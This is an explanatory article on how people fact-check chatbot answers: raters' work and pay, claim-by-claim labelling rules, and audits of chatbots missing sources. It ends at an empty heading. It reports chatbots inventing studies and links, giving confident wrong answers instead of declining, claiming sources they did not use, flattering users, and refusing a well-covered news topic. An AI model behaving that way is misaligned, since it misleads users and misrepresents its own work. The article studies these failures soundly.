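# Human fact-checking of chatbot answers: missed sources, invented content and the limits of the check

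## Who checks chatbot answers, and at what point

Human fact-checking of chatbot answers means paying people to judge whether a chatbot's statements are true and supported by real sources. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other AI companies pay for this work, often through contracting firms, and use the verdicts to train and evaluate their models. The companies call these checkers raters, annotators, evaluators or AI trainers. Checkers repeatedly see two kinds of error. A chatbot may fail to find information that exists, or it may invent a source, quotation, figure or event.

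### How a chatbot comes to write something false

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns whatever follows regular patterns. Chatbots rarely misspell words because spelling is regular, but no such pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. OpenAI calls such plausible but false statements hallucinations, the usual term in the field.

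Many chatbots can also search the web. The software runs a query and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It improves accuracy, but the model still works by predicting words, and it can misstate what a page says or repeat the page's errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, cites a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The query can also miss a page that has the right information, which is harder to notice.

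### The people and their work

AI companies often find checkers through a middleman. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), describes how platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train models for OpenAI, Meta and others. The Global Investigative Journalism Network estimates that hundreds of thousands of gig workers worldwide correct and shape chatbot answers. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of the others, according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Neither count separates fact-checkers from workers who do other tasks.

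Journalists are obvious recruits for checking chatbot answers. For Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), Andrew Deck interviewed several, most of them contributors to Outlier, which is owned by the data company Scale AI. He found job listings with titles such as "AI writing evaluator", "freelance writer" and "fact checker". Scale AI was replacing "fact checker" with "AI trainer" at the time so that nobody would mistake the job for content moderation.

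Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter in California, checked chatbot answers in 30-minute blocks. She read real, anonymised chat histories from products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and scored the replies against a rubric. If a user had asked what Hamlet's soliloquy means, she had to make sure that the reply addressed the soliloquy and interpreted it in line with current thinking. She looked up scientific and mathematical statements. Many of Deck's interviewees compared the job to "spot checking" a news story: they concentrated on figures, proper nouns and stated facts, and they marked hallucinations and places where the chatbot had used a wrong source. A spot check covers only a sample, so it misses errors elsewhere in the answer. Cory Clark, a photojournalist in Philadelphia, said that, unlike in reporting, he didn't have to interview anybody. That makes the work easier, but it limits the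 check to published material.

A journalist who trains AI may not be checking facts. Of the four freelancers Gretel Kahn interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, only one described doing so. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot, Grok. A big part of her job was to trace how the model had arrived at an answer and correct it when it made up facts, especially on politics, crime and news. Tracing can show whether an error came from a bad page, a misreading of a good one, or no page at all. Khan also corrected transcripts of speech in different accents and fixed unnatural phrasing. Darius Osborne labelled AI-generated videos for Meta and felt that he was not using journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq anonymised images and flagged incorrect language for Invisible Technologies, and Bettina Blass wrote the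 rules that a German start-up's tool follows to turn press releases into news articles.

For a Guardian investigation, Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters judge chatbot answers for Google. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted the investigation in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One of the employees rated replies for factuality, meaning whether they were true, and for groundedness, meaning whether they cited accurate sources. A reply can pass one test and fail the other. GlobalLogic divides its staff into generalist raters and "super raters", and most of its early hires had been teachers.

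Some recruiters now advertise fact-checking AI output as a separate job. Alignerr wants "Fact-Checking Analysts" to compare AI-generated statements with authoritative sources, flag wrong, outdated or unsupported claims, and document their sources and reasoning. Virtual Vocations' *Fact-Checking Analyst* (2026), a listing with almost the same wording, requires strong research skills but no background in journalism or fact-checking.

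Pay varies enormously:

| Work | US dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist rater for Google, starting wage | 16 | Guardian, in Casilli |
| Super rater for Google, starting wage | 21 | Guardian, in Casilli |
| Outlier projects, Eliza Partika | 17–20 on most | Nieman Lab |
| Outlier projects, Carla McCanna | about 35 | Nieman Lab |
| Fact-Checking Analyst, advertised | 40–120 | Alignerr |
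| Specialist AI training, top rates | 150 and more | Bianet |

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income from this work because the supply of projects varies. Clark ran out of projects one summer and had to find another part-time job. Khan and Osborne told the Reuters Institute the technology companies paid them better than journalism. Farooq, who was paid by the task, and Blass, who was paid by the hour, usually earned more from reporting.

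### A review task in Project Lily

The most detailed public description of a single review task comes from Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, who saw instruction guides, the rating system and real user prompts. Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for work in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and then goes through three stages:

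1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, though it sometimes shows a summary of what that person has used ChatGPT for before.
2. Summarise what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT has generated to the prompt.

The summary matters because a reply can be true in every sentence and still answer the wrong question. Writing down the request commits the contractor to one reading of it before the comparison begins.

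Accuracy is only part of what the contractors grade. Under one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. OpenAI also has the contractors train ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human. So a contractor choosing between a friendly reply with one wrong date and a clumsy reply with none has to weigh accuracy against style, and the score reflects both.

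Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review of chats for users who opt in. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

### Four points at which a person may check

The value of a check depends on when it happens. The earliest check comes before the model has written anything, when a person writes an example answer for it to learn from. Kahn found advertisements for people to "write detailed top-tier original content" that companies use to improve their models. The writer has to get the facts right, because the model may learn the writer's mistakes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, one of the GlobalLogic workers in the Guardian investigation, did similar work. She entered details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer into Google's model, though she was not an expert on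 the subject.

In another common arrangement, a person grades what the model writes. Project Lily works this way, and so does much of Outlier, where developers often use the grades to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method adjusts the model to produce more of what people rated highly, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict the ratings.

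Grades can also serve purely as a measurement. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%, meaning that it gave no specific answer. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate was about 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini. A developer can use figures like these to choose between models, but not to identify which future answers will be wrong.

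Outsiders also check chatbot answers after release. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models answered with misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a published correction was not enough to fix the answers.

Android Authority quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well the systems work. The scores may still have an indirect effect, since engineers who see a bad one will presumably change something. The raters themselves often can't tell what their verdicts are for. One told the Guardian that she and her colleagues had no idea where the work was going or how Google used it.

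The last chance to check an answer comes after the chatbot has given it and before anyone acts on it. The person checking is then usually the user, who is not paid for it and may not know the subject. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper he had co-written in 2018. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it gave the wrong year. The study was qualitative, based on poetry workshops about environmental change, and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth caught the errors because the paper was his, and he doubts he could have caught them in a summary of someone else's paper.

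Only the user can check a particular chatbot answer before it misleads someone. A chatbot composes its reply while the user waits, and no paid checker reads it first. People who write examples or rate replies affect how likely later answers are to be right, and people who run tests measure how often answers fail. Partika opened chat histories long after the users had read the replies. In 2024, an AI Overview suggested that a user put glue on pizza. Google removed such responses by hand, but only after the public had seen them.

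Human reviewers could not read every chatbot answer before users see it. If ten thousand contractors each worked 40 hours a week and spent half an hour on each conversation, they would review 800,000 conversations a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox, so even if each user had only one conversation a week, the contractors would review fewer than one in a thousand.

### One safety layer among several

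If the paid check cannot catch everything, other safeguards have to catch some of the rest. Safety researchers usually describe this with the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason proposed to explain accidents in complex systems such as hospitals. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each barrier has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes in all the barriers happen to line up. A safety layer is one of these barriers, and it is worth having even though it lets some hazards through.

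AI developers have adopted the same approach, which they call defence-in-depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. Help Net Security's article about the report, *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, includes a Swiss cheese diagram of the idea.

Shao applies this picture to hallucinations, with three slices: the training data, the training process, and the "gatekeeping" that comes afterwards. Paid checkers contribute to the training process when they write and rate answers, and to gatekeeping when their measurements influence what a company releases or withdraws. Shao also discusses weaknesses outside the checkers' work. Training data has gaps and biases. Retrieval brings in current pages, but these may contradict each other, and some may be false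 pages that someone planted. Automatic filters have trouble with subtle errors such as a fake citation. Users are the last check, but even those with good digital skills often judge a text by surface cues such as fluency and a confident tone.

The protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each let through one false statement in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But obscure facts appear rarely in the training data, a search easily misses them, a checker may not be able to confirm them in half an hour, and the user has probably never heard of them. The layers therefore tend to fail together on questions about such facts, and far more than one false statement in a thousand gets through.

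## How one answer is checked, step by step

A rater who gives a whole answer one score can easily miss a single wrong date. A closer check examines each claim, meaning each statement that a person can check separately from the rest. *Factcheck-GPT* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual steps. The checker splits the answer into claims, makes each one understandable on its own, decides which are worth checking, searches for evidence, judges what the evidence shows and corrects any errors.

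Researchers tend to publish fuller instructions for checkers than AI companies do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed recent set. The researchers collected answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and had three professional annotators judge every claim. The judgements were meant for testing automatic fact-checkers, so people made all of them, although software split the answers into claims and did the searching.

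Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Harnwick Lido, a fictional outdoor pool in an English town, is open in winter. The chatbot answers: "Yes, Harnwick Lido is open all year. It opened in 1936, and the water is 24 degrees. The council has not published visitor figures. According to Peters and Lund (2019), half of the winter swimmers are over sixty. Enjoy your swim!" The chatbot links to the lido's timetable page for the opening months and water temperature, and to a travel blog for the opening year. The council did publish visitor figures, on a page the chatbot missed, and the study by Peters and Lund does not exist.

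### Splitting the answer into claims

The lido answer contains five claims. "It opened in 1936, and the water is 24 degrees" has to be split into two claims, because one may be right and the other wrong. "It" has to be replaced with "Harnwick Lido" so that someone can look the claim up.

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It can be split into one claim per state, but also further, into claims as basic as "California exists". Wang and colleagues told their annotators to keep facts together if they depend on each other so closely that one piece of evidence should cover them all.

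Losing context does more damage than splitting too little. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. A splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker then finds that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and marks the claim false, though the original sentence was true. To test whether missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson propose rewriting the claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. If the verdict doesn't change, the missing context was harmless.

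*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often claims lose context when they are extracted from chatbot answers. Four annotators examined 451 claims extracted by an earlier program, SAFE. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted that gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports far fewer problems with a different splitter. Of 410 claims, one misstated the answer and 13 needed the surrounding text. The gap is probably due partly to the material, since that paper used biographies and texts on science and geography, while *VeriFact* used answers to real users' questions, and those answers contain more conditions and causes.

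Niwa and colleagues used the *VeriFact* instructions, which require the model to restore dropped conditions. Their annotators could also see the full answer, so they could work out a missing subject themselves.

A claim that the splitter leaves out gets no label. *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, reports this limit. Its two law-trained annotators labelled only the claims that the software had extracted, so they could not detect any that it had missed. In the lido answer, a splitter might shorten the last claim to "half of Harnwick Lido's winter swimmers are over sixty", leaving out the study. The checkers would then look for the swimmers' ages but not for the study.

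### Deciding what to check

This step removes sentences that need no check, such as "Enjoy your swim!" Wang and colleagues sorted statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as a closing question, and others. They also told annotators to skip obvious facts, such as the sun rising in the east. Of 678 claims, 661 were worth checking.

Niwa and colleagues set aside value judgements, hypothetical statements and vague comparisons. Annotators can check whether a government spends 22.2 billion yen on scholarships, but not whether it spends "a large budget". They also set aside what a model writes about its own limits, so the chatbot's wording can determine whether a sentence is checked. "The council has not published visitor figures" is a claim about the council, so annotators check it. If the chatbot had written "I cannot provide visitor figures", the user would have been no better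 informed, but annotators would have classed the sentence as impossible to evaluate.

### Finding the evidence

For each claim in the Japanese project, a language model wrote a search query and the software fetched the top 30 Google results. It kept only pages from 1,397 approved domains, including government sites, universities, companies and newspapers, and gave the annotators up to ten of them. The approved list excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might have supplied a ready-made verdict. The software also dropped PDFs because they can run to dozens of pages and take too long to read. Annotators opened the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide.

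Checking claims against a fixed set of pages is quick and easy to repeat, but the verdict can draw only on what those pages contain. Only two of the 1,913 claims had no candidate page, yet the annotators could not settle 559. A longer search would probably have settled some of them. Wang and colleagues let their annotators, who ranged from master's students to professors, search beyond the pages that software had found. The annotators had to do this for 222 claims and settled about 200 of them.

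In *Factcheck-GPT*, 34% of the claims that needed this extra search were false, compared with 19% of the rest. One reason is that a search for something that never happened mostly brings up irrelevant pages. A checker who stops at the supplied pages therefore gives up on the claims that are more likely to be false.

Searching by hand is slow, however. Wang and colleagues ran a first trial before they built a tool to help. One annotator needed more than four hours for a text of about 400 words, and finding evidence took most of that time.

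### Choosing a label

The annotators in the Japanese project chose from five labels:

| Label | When it applies | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim is correct | 929 |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that the claim is incorrect | 250 |
| Not enough information | The claim states a fact, but the pages do not settle it | 559 |
| Unevaluable | Nobody could verify the claim, even in principle | 175 |
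| Unclear | Bad splitting or grammar makes the claim unreadable | 20 (removed) |

The annotators judged 21% of the claims they could settle to be false. This figure doesn't measure how often current chatbots make false claims, because the answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions came from known misinformation.

Each label holds for a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Each claim is also rated for importance. When asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model replied that there is normally a fee. That is false, but it answers the question directly, so it counts as a "main" claim. A remark about hospital charges would be "sub" (related but secondary), and one about the colour of fire engines would be "irrelevant". In the lido answer, only the first claim is main. Main claims made up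 just a quarter of the total, so a plain error count mostly reflects side details. The models did no better on main claims than on sub claims, with about 22% of the settled claims false in each group.

Evidence often supports only part of a claim. Wang and colleagues call this partial support and give the example of a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, checked against a text that mentions only that he is CEO. The rules in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) would label the same case "cannot tell from evidence". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, breaks partial support down further. The claim may add a detail that the source lacks, turn "should" into "must", or extend advice for diabetic patients to everybody. An AI grader judged between 34% and 79% of the cited claims in that study to be fully supported,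 depending on the model. When partial support was also counted, most models had some support for the vast majority of their claims. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of "supported" claims without any disagreement about the evidence.

Claims that something did not happen need a separate rule because web pages seldom record non-events. If the candidate pages do not mention the event, Niwa and colleagues' annotators label the claim Supported, give no link and explain in a comment. This works well enough for their example, that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat starting in April 2024. It is risky for a claim like "the council has not published visitor figures", which the chatbot got wrong because it missed a page. If the software that gathers the evidence misses the same page, the checkers will label the false claim Supported.

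Along with the label, the annotator records the address of the page and copies out the passage that supports the label, so that somebody else can repeat the judgement without searching again. For a refuted claim, the annotator also marks the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the claim true. In the lido answer, that text is "1936", because the town archive gives 1963.

### Truth and source support

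The labels above concern whether a claim is true, and the annotators look for evidence in any of the candidate pages, whatever link the chatbot gave. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test for the separate question of whether the chatbot's own link supports the claim. A checker puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The test deliberately does not assess whether the source is right.

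Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The first row below is theirs, and the others are invented variations.

| Combination | Age in the claim | Cited page |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 25 | Gives his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) |
| True but unsupported | 25 | Gives only the release date |
| False but faithful to a wrong page | 27 | Misprints his birth year as 1941 |
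| False and unsupported | 30 | Gives both dates correctly |

The lido answer contains the problems shown in the second and third rows. The water is 24 degrees, but the timetable page does not mention the temperature (another page on the lido's site does), so a checker who asks only whether the claim is true will miss the problem. The travel blog gives the year as 1936, which is wrong, and a checker who asks only whether the source supports the claim will pass it.

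*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) separates three points at which a citation can fail: the link may not open, the page may not be relevant, or the page may not support the claim. In one case, a chatbot described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The link worked and the page covered Taylor series, but it defined them as infinite sums. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test with biomedical questions, the model DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342 citations to real papers. AI graders found full support for the claim in 41% of them and partial support in another 46%. The graders read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

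A page can also support the claim and still be a poor choice of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess 761,495 citations from ten models, after comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human annotators. About 31% of the citations distorted their source, and 27% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8% of the time and distorted its sources 42% of the time, while the figures for a Claude Haiku model were 30% and 12%.

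Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, found a similar weakness in Qwen Chat, a Chinese chatbot. It rarely cited unreliable pages, but in the answers that did cite them, those pages supported around 60% of the claims. A fact-checker who checked only whether the cited sources supported the claims would have accepted them.

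*HAGRID* (2023) is a collection of AI answers with cited quotations. Its annotators took three to five times as long to judge whether the quotations supported an answer as to judge whether the answer was informative, because they had to read every quotation. The project ran out of money before they had labelled all the answers.

### From three judgements to one label

Three annotators will sometimes give three different labels. Niwa and colleagues combine them by rule:

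- Supported or Refuted overrides "not enough information", even if only one annotator chose it.
- If Supported and Refuted conflict, the majority wins.
- Unevaluable and Unclear count only if all three annotators agree.

These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. The first rule makes sense because two people who failed to find a page should not outvote the one who found it. But it also lets one annotator's careless reading override the judgment of two annotators who were more careful.

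The rules work less well for claims about absence. Suppose the council's visitor figures are in a table at the bottom of the eighth candidate page. Two annotators overlook them and, following the rule for non-events, label the claim Supported. The third finds the table and chooses Refuted. The majority decides between Supported and Refuted, so the two who missed the table outvote the one who found it. Giving a quoted passage priority over a search that found nothing would fix this.

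None of the candidate pages mentions the invented study by Peters and Lund, so all three annotators choose "not enough information", as they would for a true but obscure fact. To show that the study does not exist, they would have to search outside the candidate pages, in library catalogues.

| Claim | What the annotators find | Final label | Does the chatbot's link support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
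| The lido is open all year | Timetable lists sessions in every month | Supported | Yes |
| It opened in 1936 | Town archive gives 1963 | Refuted | Yes, but the blog is wrong |
| The water is 24 degrees | Another page on the lido's site gives 24 | Supported | No |
| The council has not published visitor figures | One annotator in three finds the figures | Supported (wrongly) | No link |
| Peters and Lund found that half of the winter swimmers are over sixty | Nothing | Not enough information | No link |

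The answer now has only one recorded error, a wrong date, because neither the missed source nor the invented study is labeled as an error. The example is deliberately awkward, but every label in it follows from the published rules.

The Japanese project paid an annotation company about 2.3 million yen (USD 14,632) for 1,952 claims, including duplicates and unreadable ones. This was about USD 7.50 per claim for three judgements, which took an average of three minutes each. At that rate, checking the lido answer would cost USD 37.50. An answer with 20 claims would cost USD 150 and take three hours of work, and a thousand such answers would cost USD 150,000. Checking would cost more without software to split the answers and find the pages.

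### Marking the wrong words or rewriting the answer

Labels and marked words identify an error but don't correct it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether checkers do better if they have to correct the answer, in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*. They took 150 Chinese chatbot answers from an existing collection, Mu-SHROOM, in which annotators had already highlighted false content. Forty new participants each rewrote 15 of the answers to make them accurate, while a word processor tracked every change. Half the participants could use Google and half could use GPT-4o, so each answer was rewritten twice with each tool.

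The researchers counted every deleted token (a word or part of a word) as one the participant considered false. On average, a majority of rewriters flagged 269 tokens per answer, and a majority of highlighters flagged 195. All rewriters agreed on 157 tokens, and all highlighters on 30. Rewriters also agreed with each other more overall, scoring 0.756 to the highlighters' 0.462 on a scale where 1 means full agreement on every token. Google and GPT-4o gave similar results.

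Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused, which may be right, but the comparison was uneven. The highlighters could consult only Wikipedia, so the rewriters may simply have had better search tools. Up to six people highlighted each answer and only four rewrote it, which made it easier for the rewriters to all agree.

Deleted text is also not always false. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant put in the right film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but that was irrelevant to the corrected answer. The experiment counted the whole deleted sentence as hallucination.

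Rewriting took only about four minutes per answer, but the participants did not have to record their sources, so a reader can't tell what the new text relies on. Anyone who wants both a corrected answer and the evidence for it has to ask for both, as Wang and colleagues did.

Rewriting has a clear advantage for the lido answer because a checker who cannot confirm the study by Peters and Lund has to either keep the sentence or delete it, and many would delete it. Wang and colleagues' annotators removed four sentences just because they could not find enough evidence for them. The sentence about visitor figures is harder to catch because it looks harmless, and a rewriter would probably leave it alone unless they happened to find the council's page.

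## When a chatbot fails to find information that exists

A checker who works through an answer claim by claim can easily miss a source the chatbot should have found, because nothing in the answer points to it. Auditors avoid this problem by picking a page they know is online, asking a chatbot a question the page answers, and seeing whether the chatbot finds the page.

When a chatbot fails to find information that exists, the failure may have happened at any of four points. The software may not have searched, and the model answered from its training. It may have searched with a poor query. The page may have been inaccessible, either because the publisher blocks the chatbot's crawler (the program that collects web pages) or because the search index doesn't include it. Or the software may have fetched the right page and the model misread it. A checker sees only the answer and its links, and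 so usually has to infer which of these happened.

A user can narrow down the cause by pasting the right page into the chat and asking again. If the answer is now correct, the search was probably at fault, and if it is still wrong, the model is misreading the page. Supplying good evidence improves chatbots' verdicts on political claims, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. That suggests at least some of their errors begin with the search.

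### "No information available"

The clearest examples come from one of the largest audits of chatbot answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible, and some added questions about local news.

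Several broadcasters received chatbot replies that they had published nothing on a subject they had covered. Portugal's RTP got a reply from Perplexity that it had no information on why people hate Tesla. ZDF in Germany got similar replies from ChatGPT about the World Cup and from Perplexity about Vladimir Putin. The journalists knew their own archives, so they could immediately tell that these replies were false. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers had lifted the blocks for the test, so blocking is an unlikely cause, although a search index may take a while to add newly opened pages.

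At NRK in Norway, ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes wrote that the broadcaster had not covered a topic, or that they could not open its pages, and then offered search results that included NRK pages. In those cases the search had worked, and the model made the mistake when writing the answer.

A checker without inside knowledge has to work out who would hold the information if it existed, and look there. For visitor figures at Harnwick Lido, the fictional pool whose council had supposedly published none, that means checking the council's website and reports. It also helps to try other search terms and, for foreign news, to search in the local language. If these searches find nothing, "not enough information" is still a safer label than "supported".

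Even when a site has no coverage of a topic, a chatbot can draw the wrong conclusion from that. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. A checker therefore has to establish both whether the site covers the topic and whether a lack of coverage supports the chatbot's conclusion.

Fact-checkers should label refusals separately from failed searches. When NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was accused of abusing patients, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. NRK had covered the story extensively and suspected that a safety filter had blocked the answer, in which case a better search wouldn't have helped. The broadcasters counted only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions.

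Omissions are more common and harder to see. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of chatbot answers about US elections, judged 16% of answers accurate but missing something a voter would need, such as a deadline or an accepted way to prove identity. A further 12% could have seriously misled voters. GPT-5.5's answers were accurate, specific and complete 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. To catch an omission, a checker needs a list of what a complete answer should contain, preferably written before they read the chatbot's answer.

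### Claims without a source

A chatbot can also give the information without saying where it came from. In the EBU and BBC study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. In 54%, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, typically by naming a broadcaster in the text but linking to another source or to nothing. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini explained the causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none to CBC.

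The test may have encouraged this. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources, but complied only in its wording. Most people don't add such an instruction, so the 54% may be too high for ordinary questions.

A missing link doesn't show whether the software searched. Strauss and colleagues (2025), cited by Vykopal and colleagues, found that many answers involved no page, while for others the software fetched many pages and the model cited few. Gemini's reply to the Dutch broadcaster NOS included a more unusual explanation, that whether Türkiye belongs to the EU is so widely known that the answer didn't need a link.

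The same problem affects Google's AI Overviews. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in the overviews. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

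Without a link, the checker has to search from scratch. If a reliable page confirming the claim turns up quickly, the claim is true and the chatbot only failed to give its source. But when the search finds nothing, the checker can't tell an obscure fact from an invented one. A journalist at Switzerland's SRF had this problem with a ChatGPT answer about Chinese exports. The answer cited two sources, but many of its figures appeared in neither, and the journalist found it nearly impossible to tell which were real. Some journalists in the study needed several hours to check a single answer.

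### Links to the wrong page

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether chatbots could identify the sources of news excerpts. They took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so there was always a correct source to find. In February 2025 they gave every excerpt to eight chatbots and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries.

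The chatbots got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained an invented or broken link, and 154 of the links from Grok 3 led to error pages. Grok 3 often identified the right article but made up an address for it. The researchers classed answers that mixed right and wrong details as partially incorrect, so the 94% probably includes many answers in which Grok 3 had identified the right article.

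In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced links to nonexistent pages, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a polarising topic would think the broadcaster had quietly deleted an article. A checker can look for the headline on the publisher's site and for the address in a web archive. If both searches fail, the link is probably invented, though archives have gaps.

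Linking to a copy of an article instead of the original is a less serious error because the text may be the same. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. This mainly hurts the publisher, which gets neither the credit nor the visit, but a copy may also lack later corrections. The checker should look for a credit line and follow it to the original.

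Blocked crawlers explain only some of the Tow Center's results. Publishers list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. No publisher in the test blocked Copilot's crawler, but Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT recognised only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it.

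Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles whose publishers had blocked its crawler. The crawler may have ignored robots.txt, or Perplexity may have found the text elsewhere. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, for instance, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of the newspaper's articles on Yahoo News.

Google could find every article, so all were online and in at least one search index. The chatbots may have relied on a different index or turned the excerpts into poor queries. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a chatbot that couldn't find the article should have said so, and most rarely did. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, which cost $20 and $40 a month, got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free versions declined to answer.

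The researchers ran each query once, and they acknowledge that people may not typically use chatbots to identify excerpts. OpenAI and Microsoft were the only companies to reply, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI described its work with publishers to improve citations, and Microsoft said it respects robots.txt.

### Outdated answers

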